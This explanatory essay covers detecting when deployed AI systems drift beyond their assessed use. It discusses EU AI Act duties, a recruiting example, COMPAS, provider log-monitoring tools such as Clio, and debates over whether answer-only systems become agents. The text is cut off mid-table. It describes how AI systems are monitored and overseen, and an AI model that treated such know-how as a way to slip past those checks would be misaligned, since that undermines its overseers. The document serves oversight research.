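# How to notice when a deployed AI system is used beyond what it was assessed for

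## What it means to clear a system for a use, and how systems leave that use

Depending on the product, the developer, the customer or an outside auditor usually assesses an AI system before it is sold or put to work. The assessment usually covers only one use, with a certain task, certain users and certain surroundings. Tests showing that a program drafts good letters give little information about how well it would judge job applicants. Once the system is in use, staff find other tasks for it, technicians connect it to more software, and suppliers replace parts of it, while the assessment stays unchanged. Detecting these changes is a large part of post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a system after its release.

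### What an assessment fixes

A model is the trained program at the core of a system. In today's chatbots it is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The system, which is what people use, consists of the model, its interface, its standing instructions, its filters and its connections to other software. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that supplies much of the official vocabulary, makes the same distinction. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current Act, contains the definitions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The provider is the organisation that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system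 in its own work. A separate company, the model developer, often supplies the model.

The Act does not define a tool or an agent. A tool is a function that a model can call to read data, run code or act on other software. The tool host is whoever runs the software that receives the call. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by calling tools.

A system's assessed use is the purpose, users, setting, tools and model version that its assessment covered. Test results depend on all five. For example, an error rate measured while trained staff checked every output does not apply to an office where nobody checks.

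Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical file of a high-risk system must contain, and the list follows these elements fairly closely. The file must state the system's intended purpose and version, and describe how it interacts, or could interact, with outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems". It must also identify the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on, describe the human oversight the system needs, and include signed and dated test reports and any changes the provider has planned in advance.

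Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the assessment as a baseline that settles what the system is for and what counts as working properly, so that people can later ask whether they still have the same system. Ferrario's checklist for auditors includes fields for the target population, the assumptions about the environment, identifiers for the version and configuration, and explicit exclusions. Ferrario meant it for comparing two systems, but the same fields would serve for comparing a system with its own file. The exclusions matter because a file that lists only permitted tasks leaves open whether an unlisted task is forbidden or unmentioned.

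Many ordinary products will have no such file, because the Act requires one only for high-risk systems. For an office product, the record may be just a sales page and a short internal review. Anyone who wants to detect use beyond what was assessed must then first reconstruct what the assessment covered.

### How EU law ties duties to purpose

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore sets the limits of that use through its own descriptions, including its advertising.

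Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. It may still be covered by the assessment, because providers of high-risk systems must also evaluate the risks that arise under foreseeable misuse. An employer can therefore use a system against its instructions in a way the provider has examined, which is an easier case than a use nobody has examined.

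The definition is hard to apply to products built for many tasks. Ferrario asks what the intended purpose of ChatGPT is (answering questions, automating workflows, comforting someone on a bad day) and replies "possibly all of them". Under the European Commission's draft, the answer depends on the provider's whole presentation of the system. If the materials present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service does not help a provider whose own examples promote the excluded use. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle how the law should be interpreted.

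The Act assigns duties according to a system's intended purpose. It bans a few practices, sets strict duties for high-risk systems, requires transparency for some others and leaves most of the rest alone. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party safety check, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, subject to an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. That list includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The same model can therefore carry light duties in a drafting product and heavy ones in a recruiting product, where the provider must manage risks, document the system, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy.

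These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers would follow. By October 2026, those bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management.

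### From drafting letters to ranking applicants

An invented example helps distinguish the ways a system can leave the use it was assessed for. A software company builds a workplace assistant on another company's general-purpose model and assesses it for drafting documents. Office staff type a request, the assistant writes a letter or report, and an employee reads the text before using or sending it. The assistant's only tool is the document editor, and the assessment covers only one version of the model. Some months after an employer buys the assistant, its human resources (HR) staff start pasting in CVs and asking for a ranking. The IT department then connects the assistant to the applicant database so that they no longer have to paste anything in. Later, a software agent that the employer uses to fill vacancies begins calling the assistant whenever new applications arrive.

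When the HR staff rank CVs, they are repurposing the assistant, because they use an unchanged system for a task that its assessment did not cover. Ferrario would say that the techno-function, generating text from a prompt, is the same for a letter and for a ranking, and that only the role of the text differs. One employee can therefore repurpose the assistant by typing one sentence, and nobody will find the change by inspecting the product. Legally, it may still be the most serious kind of change. Ranking candidates, unlike drafting letters, is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and under Article 25 of the Act an employer that turns a product to a high-risk purpose can become its provider.

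The database connection gives the assistant a new tool. The provider assessed a program that received only what a person gave it, but the connected assistant can read every applicant's record and perhaps write to it. A system can also gain a tool while its purpose stays the same. If the IT department had connected the assistant to the company's email, its purpose would still have been drafting, but a bad letter could have reached a customer before anyone at the company read it.

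The assessment assumed that an employee would send the assistant a request and read the answer. The recruiting agent now sends the request, takes the ranking and moves on to its next step, which might be sending rejections, without an employee reading the ranking first. The assistant's users and setting have changed, although its code and tools have not, and a request from an agent may look just like one from a person.

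The underlying model can change without any action by the employer. The provider may move the assistant to a newer model, or the model developer may update the model without changing the product's name. Either way, the test results are for a program that is no longer running, even if staff go on drafting letters exactly as before. Under EU law, whether such a change requires a new assessment depends on whether it is a "substantial modification".

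Statistical drift is a separate problem, in which the data change but the use stays as the assessors described it. If the employer launches a new product line and its letters start to contain many words the testers never tried, the assistant may get worse at drafting, but the employer is still using it to draft letters.

In practice, people often respond to drift by changing the system, so both problems can occur together. Ferrario describes a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients into low and high priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients makes the incoming data differ from the data the provider used to build the system. The provider retrains the model in nightly updates for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. The hospital's own engineers make further changes through an interface that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays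 stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment. The system was used for triage throughout, but the response to drift had changed the model, and monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

### COMPAS in the courtroom

Repurposing predates chatbots, as the risk score COMPAS shows. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, compares a person's criminal file and interview answers with data on similar people and scores their risk of reoffending from one to ten. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Northpointe designed it to help the Department of Corrections place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Probation and parole departments used such tools first. Judges then openly adopted them for sentencing, and in 2011 the national conferences of chief justices and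 court administrators passed a resolution supporting principles for that use.

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report that went to the sentencing judge contained his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales, and a warning against using such scores to decide how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The State asked the judge to use the scores to set the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. The judge then imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

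Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about incarceration and that judges did not know whether it compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, because the judge had other grounds for it and said it would have been the same without the scores. The court let judges continue to consider COMPAS, for instance when setting the terms of probation, but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every future report containing a score to include a list of written cautions.

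One of those cautions is that COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing". Another is that risk tools need constant monitoring and re-norming because populations change, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. The court thus listed repurposing and drift as separate defects, and fixing one would not fix the other. A Wisconsin study could show how well the score predicts reoffending in that state, but not whether predicted reoffending is a sound basis for the length of a sentence, because sentences also serve deterrence and retribution.

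Nobody hid the new use from the court. The judge knew about the warning in the report and still used the scores in reaching a decision. The matter came under review because the defendant could read his own score, had a lawyer and could appeal. A job applicant whom the workplace assistant ranks low usually has no score to read.

### Function creep

Scholars of technology and law call the growth of a system beyond its original purposes "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, notes that hundreds of publications a year use the term but that none had analysed the concept. Koops defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but together the steps produce a different kind of activity, which people would have argued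 about had anyone proposed it outright. The workplace assistant fits this definition well, while COMPAS fits it less well because its move into sentencing was public.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that Koops and others treat creep as an exception. Kornweitz argues that organisations build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that it is normal for a system that controls workers' access to company grounds to go on to track attendance and then check for face masks. Koops's remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess regularly what a system does and make those responsible justify or limit any change. Kornweitz doubts that anyone can define a system's functions so neatly, and asks who gets to say what the proper purpose was.

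Kornweitz's description seems more accurate for assistants that run on general-purpose models, because companies market these products for a wide range of uses. A baseline can still be useful. If repurposing is routine, an organisation has more reason to write down what it assessed and to look for departures from it. Kornweitz also wants people to actively look for creep.

European data protection law has a related rule, purpose limitation, under which organisations may not process personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected them. The rule concerns what the data are used for, not what the system was cleared for. The employer collected the CVs to choose among applicants, and the HR staff use them for that, so they may well be complying with purpose limitation even though they are using the assistant far beyond what it was cleared for.

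### Who can see what

The AI Act would give several parties more information about high-risk systems. In Osborne Clarke's text, these systems must record events automatically, and the logs must help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can obtain the provider's logs on a reasoned request. Deployers must monitor the system's operation and tell people when a system on the Annex III list helps make decisions about them.

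All of these duties depend on how the system is classified. The provider assessed the workplace assistant as a drafting product, so nobody has to keep such logs or give such notice until someone recognises that its purpose has changed. Yet the logs would help someone recognise the change. A provider may still keep logs for its own reasons.

The assistant usually runs on the provider's servers and sends its requests to the model developer's servers. Each party can then see roughly the following.

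| Party | Place in the example | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies the general-purpose model | The requests and answers that pass through its service, as far as contracts allow; the model version; the tool calls that the model produces | What the employer does with an answer; anything at all, if the provider runs the model on its own machines |
| Provider | Sells the assistant | Prompts and outputs on its servers, within contract and privacy law; the tools that customers connect through its settings; its own changes of model | Hiring decisions; connections that the employer builds outside the product; model updates that the developer does not announce |
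| Deployer | The employer | The task, the staff, the database connection, the agent and the hiring decisions, though HR and IT may each know only a part | The provider's full test results; unannounced changes to the model |
| Tool host | Runs the applicant database | Which account read or changed which records, and when | The prompt, the ranking, and whether a person or an agent began the request |
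| Regulator | Market surveillance authority | Documents and, for high-risk systems, logs, once it asks for them | Day-to-day use; a new purpose that nobody has reported |
| Affected person | The applicant | The outcome, and a notice if the employer treats the system as high-risk | The ranking, the prompt, the tools, the agent and the model version |

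## Four views on who should watch, and what they should watch

No single party in the workplace example can see everything that happens to the assistant, and writers on AI regulation disagree about who should fix this. Some want the provider to declare a purpose and the authorities to check afterwards. Others want the provider to monitor what the system does from day to day. A third group wants outsiders to gather their own evidence. A fourth expects limited systems to exceed their limits, and would approve a system based on what it can do.

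### The provider declares a purpose and authorities supervise afterwards

This is the approach of the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and now interprets in its guidelines. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticises the approach but describes clearly how it works. Providers can sell an AI system without an authority's approval. They decide which risk category the system belongs to, work out which duties follow and usually check their own compliance. Providers of high-risk systems also register them in an EU database.

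After release, national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety, learn of problems from complaints, whistleblowers, providers' reports and their own investigations. They can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises unannounced and, under certain conditions, read source code. They can also re-examine a system that its provider classified as not high-risk, and can fine the provider or have the system withdrawn.

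The strongest argument for this arrangement is proportionality. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that developers update AI systems constantly. If every update could require a new assessment, providers would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. A declared purpose and an initial assessment give everyone a fixed point of comparison, and the provider can make the changes it planned and assessed at the outset without another assessment.

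Schnurr also warns that setting the threshold for a new purpose too low could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. Suppose an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, and HR employees use it to summarise CVs but still rank the candidates themselves. If that were enough to give the assistant a high-risk purpose, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The system would then need a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements. The same could happen to a university whose teachers draft exam questions with a chatbot.

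Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported the series or contributed to it, and such companies would benefit from a high threshold. The warning is still persuasive, because few offices that use a chatbot could carry out a conformity assessment, and no authority could check them all.

Schnurr's paper also shows the main weakness of relying on declarations. A provider that serves many customers through an API (an interface that lets their software send it requests) may find it "difficult, if not impossible" to monitor every use. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company that gives a product a high-risk purpose must register it as its own, but will do so only if it has noticed the change. As a backstop, Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether many small updates have together become a substantial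 modification, and asks the Commission's AI Office for guidance on assistants that staff gradually start using for high-risk work.

### The provider tracks the running system

Some lawyers and engineers think a declaration at the start is not enough for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that most agents share one design, a language model that calls tools. The legal duties that apply to an agent depend less on this design than on the field in which it works, what it does to other systems and whose rights it affects. A provider should therefore begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

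The argument for continuous tracking starts from the legal definition of a substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. An agent's behaviour can change without a new release, for example when it builds up memory across sessions or combines permitted tools in a way nobody tested. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift, which differs from statistical drift because the agent's conduct changes, not just its data. Language models also vary somewhat from run to run, and the provider cannot tell this variation from a lasting change unless it has recorded which tools, memory and rules were in force at each point. Without that record, it cannot show that the agent is still the system it assessed or still meets the requirements for oversight, accuracy and robustness.

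Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can lawfully put high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market. To make drift traceable, a provider would save the agent's tool list, memory and rules at set intervals and continuously compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline. If the drift passed a set threshold, the provider would reassess the agent, following a written procedure for deciding whether the change is substantial.

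The paper calls its conclusion the current legal position, but the high-risk duties behind it start only in December 2027. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet published evaluation methods good enough to prove compliance when several agents work together.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that an agent's purpose cannot widen by itself, because its standing instructions and the tools it receives strictly limit that purpose. The paper criticises the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, for worrying that agents' purposes might be "too wide". It argues that if an agent reads data it does not need, the developer has failed to restrict its access, and regulators should look at the developer's decisions about permissions.

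Nannini and colleagues agree with part of this. They too want software outside the model to enforce limits on access, because instructions cannot guarantee how a model will behave. But permissions limit what a system can access, and have much less effect on what people do with its answers. The HR staff, for example, repurposed the assistant without changing its instructions or tools.

### Outsiders gather their own evidence

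Even a provider that tracks its agents carefully may report little of what it finds. Gardhouse and colleagues object that EU authorities receive most of their information before a system goes on sale. A report that is accurate when filed can still miss the most serious effects, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it later receives. Providers must update their documents, but can generally do so through periodic reports. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have "ongoing visibility" into how agents behave in practice.

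It also notes that the Act largely overlooks the companies that build and maintain agents' tools. These companies are often neither model providers nor system providers in the legal sense, so private contracts mostly determine what they must disclose. The paper suggests that the AI Office or another central body pool the information authorities already collect under the Act. That would help with cases that involve several companies, although much of the information would still come from the developers.

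In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gathers evidence without their cooperation by monitoring public collections of tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. However prone to mistakes its model makes it, an agent that cannot send money can only give bad advice about payments. A regulator can therefore learn what agents may soon be doing by watching which tools people publish and download.

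Tracking public tools can also give early notice of new uses. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their own chatbots in April and August 2025. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein tracked the spread of public tools that let agents make payments.

The method has limits, most of which Stein states. Public collections leave out private tools, and a download does not show that an agent ever called the tool. A tool that controls a web browser does not show whether the agent is reading the news or buying shares. If agents start building their own tools as they need them, the method will stop being useful. The employer's link to its applicant database would probably be private, so a regulator using this method would never see it, but might see that recruiting tools in general were spreading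 and decide to question employers. Stein recommends tool monitoring for early, exploratory questions, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data.

Governments would also need specialists to do this work. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, whose work ranged from research policy to enforcement. METR, a private organisation that works almost entirely on evaluating the risks of advanced AI agents, had 30. The AI Office paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while METR offered its research engineers $200,000 to $340,000. A regulator that cannot recruit such specialists will depend on developers' reports, whatever the law allows it to inspect.

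### Systems are cleared by what they can do

These proposals all assume that a system's use stays limited for long enough to be worth describing. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will remove the limits. "Tool AI" here means a system that only gives answers and leaves people to act on them. The term is unrelated to the tools that models call.

Gwern is replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed such systems as a safer path and used Google Maps as his example. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could be "extraordinarily useful" without that last step.

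Gwern argues on economic grounds that people become the slowest part of the process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, implies that even infinitely fast software cannot speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/*h* if human review takes a share *h* of the total time. For example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the speed, but a competitor who removes the person does not face that limit.

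The person's checks also become less valuable as the software improves. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first the human players helped a good deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than answer-only systems. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever an answer-only system does. Where acting helps, it can do better, for instance by running an experiment or choosing which data to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by predicting moves in human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to recognize when acting is useless.

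More recent writers say that the change is under way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are making their systems more agentic because customers want it, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. In Stein's download figures, tools that change things in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use in sixteen months. This fits the web page's account, but it does not show that any particular answer-only system became an agent.

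If limits do not last, it makes sense to assess what a system could do as well as what its provider says it is for. Gwern does not propose a licensing scheme, but the EU already regulates the most powerful general-purpose models by capability. As Nannini and colleagues explain, the rules cover a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for capability, or if the Commission designates it. The model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in that designation. The provider must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, whatever customers use it for.

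The main advantage of these duties is that they apply even if no one notices a new purpose, but their generality is a weakness. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems make poor targets for regulation because their many uses have no common regulatory objective. Rules for them therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A rule about hiring software can require a test for bias against particular groups of applicants, whereas the EU's extra duties for powerful models concern large-scale dangers such as loss of control. A model could pass every test for those dangers and still rank job applicants unfairly.

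Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the capabilities of advanced systems depend on context, prompting and connections to tools. An assessment of the model alone may therefore miss what the model can do in a system that a customer later builds with it.

### Whether narrow systems stay narrow

Other writers dispute Gwern's forecast. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which many specialised AI services together provide general abilities, without a single all-purpose agent. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits but expects narrow systems to outcompete agents economically.

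*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) answers the claim about intelligence. It describes an AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, and addresses the objection that competitive systems must run experiments and call tools. Under its proposal, the predictor may call a tool if the result makes its answer to the current question more accurate. The predictor must use the result only as information, and training must never reward it for steering the world through its calls. This would give the predictor some of the advantages that Gwern attributes only to agents, but it doesn't answer the economic argument, because a person would still have to act on each answer.

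In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre notes that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow, and that many designs lie between narrow and fully general. Aguirre would apply the harshest liability only to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. Their developers would be liable for harm even if nobody could prove fault. Ordinary liability rules would cover a system that lacked one of these properties, or whose developer could guarantee that the property was manageable. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would remain under its existing regulation.

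The proposal would thus use a legal deterrent to counter the commercial pressure that Gwern describes. Gwern concedes that regulation may slow the adoption of agents but expects the pressure to continue.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a more practical case, based on lessons from policing. It recommends that public agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever they have the data and expertise to build one, because a bounded task with measurable results is much easier to check, though it notes that in many cases no such tool will be available.

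Part of this dispute comes from treating autonomy and generality as one property. Gwern's economic argument is about autonomy. It gives good reason to expect that an employer will connect the workplace assistant to the database and then stop reading its rankings, but it does not explain how a drafting product became a recruiting product. That was possible because the underlying model was general from the start, and only the product's description was narrow. A system that can only recognise speech is much harder to repurpose.

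Even so, people can find new uses for a narrowly designed system, as judges did with COMPAS, which produced only risk scores. Lighter rules for narrow systems therefore seem reasonable if the design itself limits the task and someone still checks how people use the output. The case for lighter rules is weak if only the sales material limits the task.

### Where the views fit together

Much of what these writers propose is compatible. Nannini and colleagues want tracking, which needs a baseline, and the Commission's declared purpose is part of that baseline. The versions that Nannini and colleagues would save would supply the records for Schnurr's periodic review. Stein's data could help an authority decide whom to question. EU law already applies purpose-based rules to systems and capability-based rules to models. Aguirre's lighter liability would require evidence that a system is narrow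 and stays narrow.

The remaining conflicts concern who bears the burden and whose word counts. Schnurr wants routine updates to proceed without a new assessment, while Nannini and colleagues would keep a high-risk agent off the market if its provider could not trace its behaviour. The Act lets a provider's classification stand until an authority challenges it, and Gardhouse and colleagues think this leaves too much to the provider. Some of this is a choice about how much cost to accept for how much safety. The rest turns on questions of fact:

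- Can a provider tell from usage logs that customers have turned a system to a task its assessment did not cover?
- Can anyone outside the model developer detect that the model behind a product has changed?
- How much more can the same model do when someone gives it new tools, memory or repeated attempts?
- How much of the actual use of tools and agents can outsiders observe without the developer's help?
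- Do incident reports reveal use beyond the assessment early enough to prevent further harm?
- Which changes to a system make its earlier test results unreliable?
- How often do developers place their own systems in the correct risk category?

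## Whether usage logs can show that a system's purpose has changed

When the HR staff first asked the drafting assistant to rank CVs, both the provider and the model developer could have kept a copy of the request. A provider can therefore learn of a new purpose from its records, if it keeps them, has the right to examine them and can tell from the text what people are using the system for.

### From approving applications to monitoring them

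OpenAI at first tried to settle the purpose of each product before launch. When it ended the waiting list for its API in November 2021, OpenAI (2021) said that it reviewed applications before they went live and monitored for misuse. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), originally titled "Use case guidelines", includes a changelog that shows how specific the early rules were. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram generators, and by that November the guidelines listed uses that it almost always approved.

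In October 2022 OpenAI let developers who followed its policies launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications and said it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. OpenAI believed that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers", according to reasons a developer copied into the company's forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

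Both reasons are plausible. Tens of thousands of developers were already using the platform in 2021, and a reviewer can assess only the plan a developer describes, while logs show what the product's users do. But an application for approval also records what the product is for. Without that record, an analyst who finds a product ranking CVs cannot tell whether its purpose has changed or it was a recruiting product from the start.

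The same developer then asked whether OpenAI now allowed software whose customers supply their own access keys. An access key identifies the account that pays for a request, so requests from such a product would reach OpenAI under many unrelated accounts.

OpenAI partly restored its prior approval requirement on 20 November 2026. It now requires approval for companies that give third parties direct access to its models, and for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. A company does not need approval just to build OpenAI's models into its own product. The policy also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions about employment without human review. If the workplace assistant ran on an OpenAI model, HR staff could still use its rankings as advice, but the recruiting agent could not send out rejections on its own. To enforce that rule from logs, OpenAI would have to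 find out whether anyone reads the rankings.

### How Clio groups conversations

A provider with millions of conversations cannot have staff read them all, and customers would object if it tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described how the AI company Anthropic has its own language models, called Claude, do the reading. The system works in five steps:

1. **Extracting features.** A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so a request to rank six named applicants might become "compare candidates for a job".
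2. **Clustering.** Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks a number of centre points, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group and repeats. The analyst chooses the number of groups, which can run to thousands.
3. **Dropping small groups.** Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
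4. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Checking privacy.** A model scores each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and open narrower ones.

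The main advantage of clustering for noticing repurposing is that nobody has to think of the new purpose first. A cluster of CV rankings could appear beside the letter-drafting clusters even if the provider had never considered recruiting. This matters because Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The method is also cheap, with Tamkin and colleagues estimating a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

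Clio's developers tested its accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, generated on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%, partly because the models were evasive about such material. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. They tended to keep the most harmful request, but ranking CVs does not look harmful, so a summary could leave it out if an employee drafts three letters and then asks for a ranking.

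The privacy test covered 5,000 conversations. An automated checker found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, in about 1.5% of the individual summaries and in none of the cluster descriptions. The checker was correct on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for violations of its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Staff found a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search engines this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. They also found accounts reselling access to Claude. When Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, staff looked for risks that nobody had predicted by running Clio on conversations in which the model did so.

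These cases show that a provider can find use outside its terms when it can trace patterns to accounts, but not how much it misses. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent or help find rare ones.

### What providers have measured

Later studies give a better idea of which changes logs can show. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, sorted conversations into categories the researchers had fixed in advance. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports a total of 1.5 million consumer conversations, while the HBS AI Institute describes a sample of about 1.1 million from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal identifiers and language models did the sorting, so no researcher saw a message. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, the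 researchers could run only pre-approved queries, which returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a Thoughtful Technologist blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% in 2025. Logs can therefore show a change of purpose when it is a broad shift among hundreds of millions of people. An HR department with fewer than 100 users would not appear in such results. A new task would not appear either if it fell into the same category as the old one. For example, "writing" could cover both a letter to an applicant and an assessment of that applicant.

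An agent's tool calls can be more informative than its conversations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API traffic. Unlike the public tool collections that Stein tracked, this sample records calls that agents actually made. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy, and software grouped similar calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, but other clusters included agents retrieving patients' medical records, trading cryptocurrency and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

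Anthropic could not reliably link separate API requests into a single agent's session. It could not tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. A sample of calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

The study had more evidence on Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, because the company could follow whole sessions. By default, users must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to fully automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. An assessment that assumed a person would approve every action would no longer describe how these people work, although the product allows both settings. Experienced users may still be supervising the agent, since they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The workplace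 assistant's provider could collect similar evidence, such as how often employees edit a letter before using it.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reported a pilot in which outsiders chose the questions. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the evaluator METR, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, which it classed as consequential. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

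The pilot's results depended heavily on how a researcher worded a question, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that staff withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made the descriptions misleading. If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where there is none.

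Clusters are hard to compare over time because two runs on the same data produce different ones. A cluster of CV rankings that doubles in size from May to June may have grown only because the software drew the boundaries differently. Also, about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each goes into a single cluster. Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what the categories contain. A provider looking for repurposing could use clusters to discover a new use and then build a classifier to count it.

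### Counting a new use

Suppose the provider of the workplace assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month across all its customers and has built a classifier to detect CV ranking. The classifier flags 90% of the conversations that rank CVs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The true share of CV ranking rises from 0.1% one month to 0.5% the next. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rare use.

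| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that rank CVs | 200 | 1,000 |
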